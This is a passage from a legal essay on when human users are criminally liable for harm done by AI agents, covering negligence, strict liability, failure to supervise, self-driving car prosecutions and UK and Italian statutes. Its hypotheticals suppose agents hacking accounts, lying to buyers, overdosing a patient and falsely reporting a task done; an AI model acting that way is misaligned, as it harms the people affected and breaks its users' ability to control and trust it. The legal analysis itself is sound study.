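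Suppose a furniture maker's agent tried to guess a hotel's staff password in March. In October, the furniture maker asks the agent for a rival's prices without restricting where it can log in. Under the version that requires the operator to know what the agent will do, the furniture maker is not guilty, because one earlier attempt does not make another nearly certain. Under the reckless-deployment version, a jury could convict. If the final wording left real doubt about which version Congress meant, the rule of lenity would favor the furniture maker. If Congress wants to punish reckless deployment, it could avoid the dispute by making it an offense to "recklessly deploy" an agent that hacks.

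## Guilt without foresight: negligence, strict liability and proposed offenses

Even an offense of reckless deployment would not cover a user who never noticed that the agent might hack something. A court can convict that user only of an offense that requires only negligence, or no fault at all. Such offenses already exist, mostly for deaths, pollution and the sale of goods, and some writers want more of them to cover harm done by AI agents.

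### Criminal negligence

Under the *Model Penal Code*, negligence means a gross failure to notice a serious risk. This is a higher bar than in a civil suit for damages, where any lack of reasonable care is usually enough.

A user who hasn't followed the news has a weaker defense against a charge of negligence than against one of recklessness. The traveler whose agent broke into an airline's booking system may never have heard of the 2026 intrusions, but a jury considering negligence would ask whether a reasonable person would have known about them. Krook expects negligence to cover more users as the dangers of agents become common knowledge. He also suggests that a user who tells an agent to send an email might be responsible if the email is defamatory, because the user could foresee that the agent would write and send an email. That argument is incomplete, because a jury would have to decide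 whether a reasonable person would have foreseen a defamatory email.

It is less clear how far a court should allow for a user's inexperience. Stephen Pearson (2026), in *Whodunit?*, imagines an elderly blogger who uses AI to gather news, perhaps without realizing it, and publishes a slander the system made up. The Code's official commentary would let a jury consider that a defendant was blind or had just had a heart attack, but not that the defendant was unintelligent. Inexperience with software falls between these. A court might make some allowance for the blogger, but much less for someone who gave an unfamiliar agent access to a client's bank account.

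Few serious offenses can be committed through negligence. In the Code, they are chiefly negligent homicide, injuring someone with a deadly weapon, and damaging property with fire, explosives or something similarly dangerous. The developer offense in the Hawley-Murphy bill would be another. Negligence is not enough for fraud, theft or the main federal hacking offenses, so crimes of negligence do not cover most of the harm that AI agents are known to have done.

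Pollution law is an exception, and it can reach people who were not present at the accident. Edward Hanousek supervised a quarrying project for an Alaskan railroad. One evening in 1994, while he was at home, a contractor's backhoe struck an oil pipeline beside the track, spilling oil into a river. A jury convicted him under the Clean Water Act of negligently causing the spill, because he had left that stretch of pipeline unprotected, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in 1999, ruling that the Act requires only ordinary negligence, not a gross deviation from reasonable care. A fish farmer who let an agent control the waste valves overnight would be in much the same position if the agent emptied a tank into a river.

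### Death by gross negligence

English law has no general offense of causing harm by negligence. Krook takes his test for criminal negligence from *R v Bateman* (1925), but that was a manslaughter case against a doctor whose patient had died. The modern law comes mainly from *R v Adomako* (1994), in which an anesthetist failed for several minutes to notice that a patient's breathing tube had come loose. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the death, and that a reasonable person would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death. The jury must also think the breach bad enough to be a crime. The maximum sentence for manslaughter is life imprisonment.

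Suppose a woman who looks after her father's medicines connects an agent to his automatic pill dispenser and tells it to make sure he sleeps. The agent doubles his sedative and he dies. She owed him a duty of care because she had taken charge of the medicines. A jury would probably find it obvious that letting software change the dose of a sedative might kill somebody, even if the risk never occurred to her.

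The case would be harder to prosecute if the daughter had believed the agent could only send reminders. Suppose its log recorded on Tuesday that it had begun changing doses, and she never opened the log. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to look properly at the back of a boy's eyes, where she would have seen signs of the condition that killed him five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have shown her. By the same reasoning, a jury could not treat the daughter as knowing what was in the log. The prosecutor would have to show that something else the daughter already knew made the danger obvious.

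### Natural and probable consequences

The second model in Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) is for crimes that nobody planned. It builds on the natural-and-probable-consequence rule, which some American states apply to accomplices. Under this rule, a person who helps with one crime is also guilty of any further crime by the main offender that was a foreseeable result of the first. For example, a burglar's getaway driver may be guilty of the burglar's assault on the householder, even if the driver never considered that an assault might happen.

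Hallevy's example is a robot that killed a worker at a Japanese motorcycle factory in 1981. As Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam (2022) retell it in *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, the robot identified the man as a threat to its mission, calculated that the most efficient solution was to push him into a nearby machine, and then went back to work. Industrial robots of that period repeated set movements and did not make such judgments, so the story is best treated as a hypothetical.

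Even as a hypothetical, the example fits the rule badly. Kingston points out that the accomplice must be aware that some criminal scheme is under way, and running a motorcycle factory or asking for a cheap flight is not a crime. The rule can't extend liability without a first crime, so a court can rely only on ordinary negligence, which is enough for only a few offenses.

The rule could matter more to a user who did plan a crime. If a user sends an agent to steal a customer list and it blackmails the customers, an American prosecutor might argue that the blackmail was a foreseeable result of the theft. But the prosecutor would have to persuade the court to extend the rule from human accomplices to AI agents. The Model Penal Code rejects the rule, and California abolished it for murder in 2018.

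England had a related rule until the UK Supreme Court decided *R v Jogee* in 2016. Jogee stood outside a house with a bottle, shouting encouragement, while his friend Hirsi stabbed a man inside with a kitchen knife. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part in the attack and realized that Hirsi might use the knife intending serious harm. The Supreme Court set the murder conviction aside. The judges thought it anomalous that an accomplice could be guilty of murder with less fault than the killer needed, and noted that such an accomplice would generally be guilty of manslaughter.

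The rule rejected in *Jogee* required the defendant to have foreseen the further crime. The American rule requires only that a reasonable person would have foreseen it, so the court's reasoning is an even stronger objection to the American rule.

The UK Supreme Court gave the example of a person who encourages a friend to take a bicycle without permission and return it after use. If the friend keeps it, the friend is guilty of theft, but the person who encouraged him is guilty only of the lesser offense of unauthorized taking. Similarly, a user who has an agent log in to a colleague's account to copy one file should not be guilty of any fraud the agent then commits from that account.

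The rule differs when someone dies, because *Jogee* kept the objective test for manslaughter. A person who takes part in an unlawful act is guilty of manslaughter if someone dies and all sober and reasonable people would have realized that the act carried a risk of some harm. If a user has an agent hack into a neighbor's heating and switch it off on a freezing night, and the neighbor dies, the user may be guilty of manslaughter even if the possibility of death never occurred to them.

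### Strict liability

Speeding is a familiar example of a strict liability offense, since a driver who exceeds the limit is guilty even if they honestly believed they were under it. Legislatures use strict liability mostly for regulatory offenses with modest penalties. English courts presume that Parliament meant to require fault unless the statute shows otherwise. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), a teacher had let a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. The House of Lords quashed her conviction for managing premises used for that purpose. The presumption matters to many users of AI agents because their position is similar to that of an absent landlady.

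Where liability is strict, the case depends on whether the user did the prohibited act. If an agent runs an online wine shop and accepts an order from a 16-year-old, the shop's owner has sold the wine, because the software has no wine of its own to sell. It is harder to say who made a statement that only the software composed.

Many strict liability offenses allow a due-diligence defense. Once the prosecutor proves the prohibited act, the defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took proper care. This reverses the usual burden of proof, although the defendant only has to show that they more likely than not took such care.

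### The fourth phone seller

The fourth phone seller gave the agent the same instruction as the others did, but never considered that it might say anything untrue. This seller is not guilty of fraud in either country, however careless the oversight was.

A prosecutor in England could instead use the consumer offenses in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, which came into force in April 2025. A trader commits one of them through a commercial practice that involves false information about a product and is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision, such as buying, that they would not otherwise have made. Telling buyers that a worn battery is new qualifies. The prosecutor need not prove knowledge, dishonesty or intention, and Reed Smith (2025), a law firm, warns businesses that the threshold for liability is very low. The maximum sentence is two years in prison,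 compared with ten for fraud.

The defendant must be a trader, meaning someone acting for the purposes of a business. The Act defines "business" to include any undertaking carried on for gain. Someone selling 200 used phones is very likely a trader, but someone selling their own old phone is not.

The seller might argue that the agent gave the false information. The Act covers traders who act personally or through "another person", but an AI agent is not a person. The prosecutor probably doesn't need that provision, because selling the phones was the seller's own commercial practice, and it involved false information no matter what wrote the messages.

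The fourth seller's best defense is section 238, *Defence of due diligence and innocent publication*. The seller must prove that the offense was due to another person's act, information from another person, a mistake or accident, or some other cause beyond the seller's control. The seller could argue that the lie was an accident or the developer's fault, but blaming the developer normally requires written notice to the prosecutor at least seven clear days before the hearing. The seller must also prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offense. Someone who never thought about false statements can hardly have taken precautions against them. The seller therefore can't use this defense and is probably guilty of this offense, even though the same lack of thought rules out a fraud conviction.

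The Act also contains a recklessness offense that this seller might commit. It applies when a trader's practice falls short of the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect, and the trader knows this or is reckless about it. A trader who "fails to have regard" to whether the practice falls short counts as reckless, even with no reason to think there was a problem. This is harsher than the *Caldwell* test, which required an obvious risk. The due-diligence defense does not apply to this offense.

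A private seller can be criminally liable too. *Unfair commercial practices*, guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, explains that the rules also cover traders who help consumers sell to other people. That could include a company that provides a selling agent. If the company commits an offense because of something the private seller did, such as telling it that an old battery was new, the seller is also guilty, despite not being a trader.

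All four phone sellers are probably guilty of the offense of misleading buyers, although the first wanted the lie and the fourth never imagined it. That difference can affect only their sentences. In the United States, California comes closest to the English result. A seller there commits a misdemeanor by making an untrue advertising claim that they should have known was untrue by taking reasonable care. The fourth seller wrote the stock list and would have recognized the lie if they had read a single message.

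### Executives and large companies

If the phone seller had traded through a company, the company would be the trader, and a director would also be guilty if the offense was attributable to the director's neglect. American law has a harsher rule for some executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors had found signs of rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, written to Park, and found more when they returned. Park had left the cleaning to subordinates he trusted, but he was guilty under food and drug law because he had the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and had not done so.

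Park's fine was only $50 on each of five counts. But in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

Suppose a grocery chain lets an agent manage its suppliers, and the agent cancels the pest-control contract to save money. Under *Park*, the chain's president cannot escape liability just because the cancellation came as a surprise. The president may argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation, but that argument is weak if they could have had somebody check canceled contracts, even though nobody could have predicted which one the agent would cancel. The rule covers only food, drugs and similar matters of public welfare, so it would not help to convict an executive whose agent committed fraud.

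The United Kingdom has created an offense for that problem, but only large organizations can commit it. Since September 1, 2025, a large organization has been guilty of failure to prevent fraud if an "associated person" commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud or it was reasonable to have none. An organization is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. The prosecutor does not have to show that any director knew about the fraud.

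The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created the offense of failure to prevent fraud. Under the Act, an organization's associated persons are its employees, agents and subsidiaries, and others who perform services for it. An AI agent does not qualify because it is not a person. It also cannot commit the required fraud offense, because software has no dishonest state of mind.

The company could still be guilty if a person commits fraud. If a sales manager suspects that the agent is misleading customers and keeps giving it more stock to sell, the manager may be guilty of fraud, and the company would then have to defend its procedures. If nobody suspects anything, nobody has committed a fraud that the company failed to prevent. A company that replaces its sales staff with AI agents therefore reduces its exposure to this offense, even if the agents mislead customers as often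 as the staff did. Parliament could remove that advantage by extending the offense to acts of software that would be fraud if a person did them.

### Krook's proposal and Pearson's opposite

Krook wants to make users strictly liable for the commonly known risks of AI agents. He would apply the same rule to people agents hire, and would add an offense of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. His model is the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable for the harm it does even if no fault is proved. The user would be the keeper, and an agent might count as dangerous if it had no safeguards or was known to commit crimes.

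The Animals Act deals with compensation, so it is a better precedent for civil liability than for criminal liability. The proposal is also less strict than it sounds, because Krook accepts that the test would probably involve foreseeability in practice: a user could not know that an agent was dangerous if it had never misbehaved. Proving that a danger was common knowledge is close to proving that a reasonable person would have known of it. The main difference from negligence is that a user who took every sensible precaution would still be guilty.

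As with recklessness, liability would depend largely on how broadly a court described the risk. A rule based on the risk that an agent might misbehave somehow would cover almost any crime, while a rule limited to well-known types of harm might cover break-ins but not false claims about phone batteries.

Pearson proposes nearly the opposite, a "negligence shield" under which users would answer for an AI system's torts and crimes only if they were at least reckless. Users would lose the shield if they had expertise in AI, if the same model had already done something similar when they used it, or if they chose a system obviously designed to be dangerous. When the shield applied, the company that developed or marketed the system would be liable. Pearson fears that people will avoid a useful technology if they might be liable for errors they don't understand. He also thinks rules about wild animals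 are a poor fit for AI, because the dangers of ChatGPT are much less obvious than those of a bear or a Komodo dragon.

That argument is weaker for an agent with passwords and a payment card than for a chatbot. The shield would also have a limited effect on criminal law, because fraud and hacking already require more than negligence. It would matter for manslaughter, where it could protect the daughter who connected an agent to her father's pill dispenser. There seems to be little reason to protect her but not a daughter who carelessly misread the label on the bottle.

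A more basic objection to Krook's proposal is that a conviction expresses blame, and it is unjust to blame people who did nothing wrong. The usual reply is that users choose to run the agent and keep the profits, so they should also bear the losses. Krook, writing about developers, adds that strict liability encourages vigilance, as it does in chemical manufacturing.

The reply is a good reason to make users compensate victims, but a weaker reason to convict them. Compensation moves the loss to the person who gained, while a conviction may end someone's career without repairing anything. The reply is also stronger against a business that saved three salaries by using an agent than against a pensioner who used one to sell a sofa. A due-diligence defense answers most of the objection, because careful users can avoid conviction and prosecutors still don't have to prove what anyone was thinking.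 If legislatures want a new offense for users who foresaw nothing, the English consumer offense is a better model than the Animals Act.

### Prosecuting the agent itself

Hallevy's third model would make the AI system itself the offender. Kingston thinks it is relatively simple to attribute the conduct element to software, but much harder to attribute a guilty mind. The model would therefore work most easily for strict liability offenses such as speeding by a self-driving car.

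Lagioia and Sartor argue that an AI system's internal states could be relevant too. They compare two medical robots, each of which gives a patient a drug that proves fatal. One does not know that the patient is allergic to the drug, while the other knows and gives it anyway, perhaps to avoid a more expensive treatment. These are different defects and call for different responses, but engineers could reprogram the second robot without a criminal trial.

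*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) makes a coherent case for punishing AI, drawing on corporate and strict liability, but rejects the idea because of its drawbacks and the radical legal changes it would require. Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, possibly with more civil liability. In a 2024 article that Krook discusses, Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor consider a separate system of penalties, outside criminal law, to deter AI agents. Krook doubts that punishment would work. If a court punished one running copy, the user could start again in a new chat window, and if it punished the whole model, it would also punish copies that had done nothing.

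Treating the agent as the offender might also help its user, who would then be at most an accomplice. Under *Jogee*, an accomplice to a strict liability offense must intend to encourage or assist the prohibited act and must know the facts that make it prohibited. The fourth phone seller did not know that the agent was telling buyers the batteries were new. The seller is probably guilty as a trader but would have to be acquitted as the agent's accomplice.

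## When failing to supervise becomes a crime

Most of the charges considered so far rest on something the user did, such as starting the agent or approving a step. But a user may leave the messages unread, or see that something is wrong and let the agent carry on. People who call this a criminal "failure to supervise" may mean either that it helps prove the user started the agent recklessly, or that it is itself the crime.

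Suppose a user starts an agent on Friday evening and goes camping for the weekend without a phone. If the charge is based on starting the agent, the jury considers what the user knew at that time, and the camping trip matters because it shows the user knew nobody would be watching. If the user had planned to check the agent every morning but spent the weekend in the hospital, the same two days without supervision would prove very little about what the user knew on Friday.

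To treat the user's inaction over the weekend as the crime itself, a prosecutor must show that the user had a legal duty to act. In *R v Evans* (2009), the English Court of Appeal illustrated the general rule with the example of a fit adult who watches a child drown in shallow water. The adult commits no crime if they had no prior responsibility for the child.

### Where a duty could come from

Some duties to supervise come from statutes. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 makes it an offense for an employer to expose the public to safety risks from its business if it could reasonably have avoided them. A warehouse company whose agent directs forklift trucks near visitors would probably have to supervise the agent to some extent. No similar statute requires a private seller to read what an agent writes to buyers.

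A contract can also create a duty. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), a railway gatekeeper went to lunch and left a crossing gate open, and a train hit a cart and killed a man. The gatekeeper was guilty of manslaughter, although his contract was only with the railway company. A technician hired to watch an agent that controls a hospital's oxygen supply would be in much the same position. Most users have no such job. A developer's terms of service may tell them to supervise the agent, but that is a promise to the developer, and it would be a stretch to treat it as a duty to everyone the agent deals with.

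*Liability for Manslaughter by Omission*, an article on English law, also lists close family relationships and voluntarily assumed responsibility. These duties protect particular people from harm of any kind. A parent has to protect a small child from a dangerous agent as from any other danger, but has no family duty toward the agent's other victims. The daughter who took charge of her father's medicines had assumed responsibility for him. A user might do the same by telling a frail neighbor that the agent will call an ambulance if she falls. The court in *Evans* thought a duty could arise where someone has come to depend on the defendant.

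Control of a dangerous thing is a less certain source of duty. Just Security discusses Marjorie Knoller, a California woman whose two large dogs killed a neighbor in the hallway of their apartment building. The dogs had threatened people or got out of control about 30 times before, and Knoller admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the appeals concerned how much danger she had to be aware of. But Knoller had taken the dogs through the building unmuzzled, so her case is better authority on reckless acts than on omissions. The comparison is also weak for an agent that books restaurants, though it would be closer for one with a known history of repeated break-ins.

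Creating a danger is the source of duty most likely to matter to ordinary users, because they start the agent.

### *R v Miller*

James Miller was squatting in an empty house. One night he lay down on a mattress, lit a cigarette and fell asleep. He woke to find the mattress smoldering. He later told the police that he had nothing to put the fire out with, so he went into the next room and went back to sleep. The house caught fire. A jury convicted him of arson, and he received six months in prison.

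The appeal was difficult because Miller was asleep, and so not at fault, when the mattress caught fire. His fault came later, when he failed to act. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction by treating everything from lying down with the cigarette to leaving the room as one act.

The House of Lords also upheld it, in 1983, but preferred to say that Miller had a responsibility to deal with a danger he had created. Lord Diplock thought the two explanations led to the same result, but that responsibility was easier to explain to a jury. A person who realizes, before the damage is complete, that their own act has put someone's property at risk must do what they can to prevent or reduce the damage, even if the original act was innocent. The highest court in Massachusetts had reached a similar result 60 years earlier in *Commonwealth v. Cali*, about a man accused of leaving an accidental fire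 to burn so he could collect the insurance.

*A Comment on R. v. Miller* (Ziff, 1984) compares *Miller* with *Fagan* (1969), in which a motorist accidentally stopped his car on a police officer's foot and then refused to move it. The court convicted him of assault because the assault was still going on when he decided to leave the car there. A prosecutor might likewise call running an agent one continuous act. But Fagan stayed in the driver's seat and switched off the engine, and one judge still thought he had merely failed to move. A user in bed while the agent works has done even less, so the duty in *Miller* is a better basis for a charge.

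### Finding out halfway through

Suppose a user has an AI agent run the heating in a rented workshop and has no reason to expect trouble. At midnight, an alert on the user's phone shows that the agent has turned the heat off. It is −10°C outside, and the user knows that the pipes are full of water. The user could turn the heat back on from the phone, but goes back to sleep. At four in the morning, the landlord's pipes burst.

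Under *Miller*, the user is guilty of criminal damage if they realized that the pipes might burst. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the agent's decision counts as the user's act, because the user created the danger by giving the agent control of the heating and committed the offense by ignoring the alert.

The agent's unexpected choice is unlikely to remove the duty, because even a human's choice did not remove it in *Evans*. Gemma Evans obtained heroin for her 16-year-old half-sister, Carly, who injected herself. Evans recognized the signs of an overdose, but she and their mother were afraid of getting into trouble and put Carly to bed instead of calling for help. Carly died during the night. Under *Kennedy*, the manslaughter case about the syringe, supplying the drug could not make Evans guilty, since the injection was Carly's own act. But the Court of Appeal upheld her conviction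 for failing to get help. It held that someone who has created or contributed to a dangerous situation must normally take reasonable steps to save the other person once they know, or ought to know, that the situation has become life-threatening.

The user must be at fault while the damage can still be prevented. A user who first sees the alert at seven, after the pipes have burst, is not guilty of breaking them. But if water is still pouring into the shop downstairs, the user has to act to limit that damage.

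The duty in *Miller* begins only when the user becomes aware of the danger, so it does not require anyone to look at the phone. Miller himself would not have committed arson if he had slept until the firefighters arrived. Similarly, a user who leaves an agent running overnight and never checks it may have been reckless to start it, but does not breach this duty by sleeping. The rule is stricter where someone dies, because under *Evans* it can be enough that the user *ought* to have known of the danger to life.

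Once the duty exists, a person must take reasonable steps but need not succeed. Ziff cites *Green v Cross* (1910), in which a farmer's trap caught a dog and about two hours passed before the police released it. The judges who allowed the prosecution to continue treated the farmer's response as a question of degree, and nobody argued that he had to risk being bitten. In the workshop, turning the heat back on would normally be enough. If the agent kept turning it off, the user would have to cut off its access or call the landlord.

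Ziff also argues that a defendant who honestly believed their steps were adequate should not be guilty of an offense that requires recklessness, because otherwise a clumsy response to an accidental fire would become arson. So if the user tells the agent to restore the heat and believes its false report that the heat is back on, the user has a good defense.

The prosecutor must also prove that acting would have made a difference. Albion Chambers, a group of English barristers, gives the example of *R v Broughton* (2020), in which a young woman died after taking drugs. A medical expert put her chance of surviving with prompt treatment at 90%, but could not say beyond reasonable doubt that it would have saved her, so the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of the man who had failed to get help. Kolt doubts that monitoring works well for agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale. That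 speed can also help a user's defense. If an agent deletes a customer's records in four seconds, a user who saw the deletion begin and did nothing may not have caused any of the loss, because there may have been no time to stop it.

### What the second phone seller should have done

If the second phone seller merely left the agent running after becoming suspicious on Tuesday, *Miller* is hard to apply. That case concerned a result, a burned house, whereas fraud by false representation requires somebody to *make* a statement. It is not obvious that a person who fails to stop a new lie has made one.

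A prosecutor would do better to focus on buyers who had read a lie but not paid. In *DPP v Ray* (1973), a man ordered a restaurant meal intending to pay, changed his mind after eating it, waited for the waiter to leave the room and ran. The House of Lords held that by sitting there he was still representing himself as an honest customer. By the same reasoning, a message sent on Monday saying that a battery is new is still a representation when the buyer pays on Wednesday. A seller who by then suspects the message is false and dishonestly takes the money may be guilty of fraud.

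The *Fraud Act 2006* also has a separate offense of dishonestly failing to disclose information that the defendant has a legal duty to disclose. English contract law generally requires a seller who discovers that an earlier statement was false to correct it before the buyer commits. The prosecutor can therefore rely on a duty that arises from the sale, whoever or whatever wrote the message. The argument is stronger if the seller has read the false statement than if the seller only suspects there was one.

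Courts have not yet worked out when failing to supervise an AI agent is a crime. Ziff notes a general objection to duties created by judges, which is that nobody can know before the first case that doing nothing is a crime. He answers that the offense, such as murder or arson, already existed in a statute, and breaching the duty is only one way of committing it. That is a reasonable answer for Miller, who could hardly have thought it acceptable to leave a house to burn. It would be much less persuasive if a court imposed a new duty to read an agent's log every evening.

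### People who were supposed to watch the road

The closest real prosecutions involve people in cars that were fully or partly driving themselves. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a dark street in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. According to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her or predict her path. Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. The authorities said she was watching *The Voice* on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees.

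Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Arizona defines endangerment as recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. She therefore admitted to a higher level of fault than the original charge required, but avoided a homicide conviction.

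Prosecutors did not charge Uber because they found "no basis for criminal liability". According to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, the company settled with Herzberg's family and took more than 90 test cars off Arizona's roads. Federal accident investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the main cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing causes.

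Kevin Aziz Riad, the limousine driver whose case Mukherjee and Chang cite, was at the wheel of his Tesla in Gardena, California, in December 2019 with Autopilot on. The car left a freeway at 74 miles per hour, ran a red light and hit a Honda, killing both people inside the Honda. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged him in October 2021 with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that this was apparently the first American felony case over a fatal crash involving a partly automated car. He pleaded not guilty, then changed his plea to no contest, which let him accept conviction without admitting guilt.

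He had faced more than seven years in prison. He was sentenced to two years of probation with 90 days of house arrest, 100 hours of community service and 31 days of work service, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. A judge later ordered him to pay about $23,000 to the victims' families. Tesla recalled more than two million cars on the day of that hearing to fix a defective system for checking that drivers were paying attention, according to Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023). Both families were suing Tesla.

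A newer case may concern the driver's own driving rather than his supervision of the car. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver, Michael Butler, told police that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, and that he had changed the music and then "passed out". Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with manslaughter and Avila's family sued Tesla. A Tesla executive said that Butler had overridden the system by flooring the accelerator. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that case documents also say he overrode it seconds before the crash. If he did, the prosecutor can rely on that act, unless he was unconscious and his foot merely fell on the pedal.

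These cases are weak authority for prosecuting people who fail to supervise software. Vasquez and Aziz Riad both took plea deals, so no jury decided how closely they had to supervise it. The law also regarded them as driving, which is an act rather than a failure to act.

### Britain's user-in-charge

The United Kingdom has chosen a different rule for cars that need no supervision. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as a person sitting where they could take control of an authorized vehicle while its self-driving feature is on. That person commits no offense arising from the way the vehicle drives itself. When the Act became law, this immunity still needed a start date.

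The immunity ends if the vehicle issues a "transition demand", a call for the human to take over, and the time allowed for doing so runs out. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or bad parking if the user walks away from the car. It also does not protect a user who is drunk or has no license, or someone who tampers with the vehicle so that it drives itself where it isn't authorized to. A defendant claiming the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not run out.

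Parliament could excuse the user because it made someone else responsible. According to the law firm SHMA, a vehicle qualifies only if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally", and each authorized vehicle must have an organization that answers for how it drives. Nobody has approved ordinary shopping agents in this way or agreed to answer for everything they do. Vasquez and Aziz Riad would not have qualified for this protection either, since Uber's car was a test vehicle that depended on a human backup, and Tesla tells drivers to stay fully attentive while using Autopilot.

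Still, the transition demand is a useful model for AI agents because, like *Miller*, it requires a person to respond to a danger but not to watch for one constantly.

### How far the driving comparison goes

*Vasquez* is a poor guide to the case of the furniture maker whose agent is copying a rival's price list. A driver has a settled legal duty to watch the road and can usually see the danger through the windshield, though there may be only seconds to react. The furniture maker has no general duty to watch the agent and sees nothing unusual, and the copying may be finished before anyone could intervene.

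In other cases the differences count against the user. Someone who learns on Tuesday that an agent is cheating customers has all day to stop it, while a driver at 74 miles per hour has to react almost immediately. The comparison with drivers also works better for people whose job is to watch. An employee paid to stop an agent from opening the wrong valve at a chemical plant is in nearly the same position as Vasquez.

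### Blaming the nearest human

Such an employee may also object, as Mukherjee and Chang do, that blame falls on the nearest human. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. People are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. Vasquez's lawyer told the court that Uber should not have put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was "not a question of if but when".

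One reply is that a person could have avoided Vasquez's failure. Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver would have seen Herzberg in time to stop. The law also offers some protection against the worst cases, since a homicide prosecutor must prove that the defendant's failure caused the death, and negligence under the *Model Penal Code* must be gross. Convicting Vasquez also did not require letting Uber off, because one party's guilt does not reduce another's.

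Prosecutors did not charge Uber, though, and because Vasquez took a plea deal, no jury decided whether her failure to supervise was gross. The objection is therefore a fair criticism of how prosecutors choose defendants, even if Vasquez was guilty.

Suppose a company requires a clerk to approve 400 payments a day proposed by an AI agent. In an eight-hour day, the clerk has 72 seconds for each, but a proper check takes five minutes. When a fraudulent payment gets through, the clerk's name is on the approval. But a prosecutor should look first at the manager who set the quota, because the clerk did what any careful person could do in the time available.

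A private user has less reason to complain. The phone seller chose to give an agent 200 phones to sell with no approval step, so the nearest human also designed the job.

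## What supervision would keep a user clear of guilt

No general criminal statute in the United States or England specifies how closely a user must supervise an AI agent. The standard has to be inferred from what a prosecutor would need to prove under the fault tests and which precautions would make that untrue or hard to prove.

Italy has come closest to writing down a standard. On August 4, 2026, its government gave final approval to a decree that adds article 437-bis to the criminal code. Rinaldini (2026) explains in *Intelligenza artificiale* that the offense covers people who design, produce, sell or professionally use a high-risk AI system and leave out technical safeguards or necessary human oversight. The omission must create a concrete danger to somebody's life or safety, to the public or to national security. The prison term is one to five years if the danger is to individuals and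 two to eight if it is to the public or the state.

"High-risk" is a category in the European Union's AI Act that includes many systems used in critical infrastructure, hiring and policing. A water company that let an agent run its safety controls unsupervised might commit the Italian offense, but a phone dealer whose agent lied about batteries would not. The June draft also punished gross negligence, and Piva warned in the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore* that professional users were at risk. The government then changed the rule for these users, but the official gazette had not published the final text by September, so it was unclear how careless they would have to be to be convicted.

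### What each precaution helps to rebut

Some precautions make the harm less likely, while others are mainly evidence of what the user wanted or believed. Few do both well.

| Decision | Finding it helps to rebut | What it cannot rebut |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an agent with a good record on similar tasks | Recklessness or negligence in starting it | Intent, since a user can give a reliable agent a criminal task |
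| Stating limits in the instruction | Purpose, including conditional intent | Recklessness, if the user knew that the agent ignored such limits |
| Restricting access and money | Recklessness or negligence about harm that needed more access | Fault for harm the agent could do with the access it had |
| Requiring approval for risky actions | Recklessness, if the user reads the requests | Knowledge of what the user read and approved |
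| Keeping and reading logs | Willful blindness and negligence | Knowledge of what the user read |
| Responding to warnings | Recklessness in carrying on | Fault in starting the agent |
| Stopping the agent | Breach of a duty to act | Guilt for crimes already complete |
| Repairing the harm | The suggestion that the user welcomed it | Guilt for crimes already complete |

### Before the agent starts

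A seller with 200 phones could have an agent sell ten first and read every message it sends before letting it sell the rest. If the messages were honest, the seller would have a reason to believe that the risk was low, which would help in defending against a charge that requires recklessness. But the trial is weaker evidence of the actual risk. An agent that lies in one sale in 20 would still complete ten sales without a lie about 60% of the time, so a jury considering negligence could decide that ten was too few.

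The wording of the task is the best evidence of the user's purpose. For an agent selling phones, "Describe each battery as the stock list does, and leave a phone unsold if you can't sell it honestly" is a better instruction than "obey the law" because it covers the likely lie and tells the agent what to do if honest selling fails. A prosecutor would then struggle to argue that the seller had accepted fraud as a fallback. The instruction doesn't help a seller who adds it as cover while telling a friend that the agent will ignore it.

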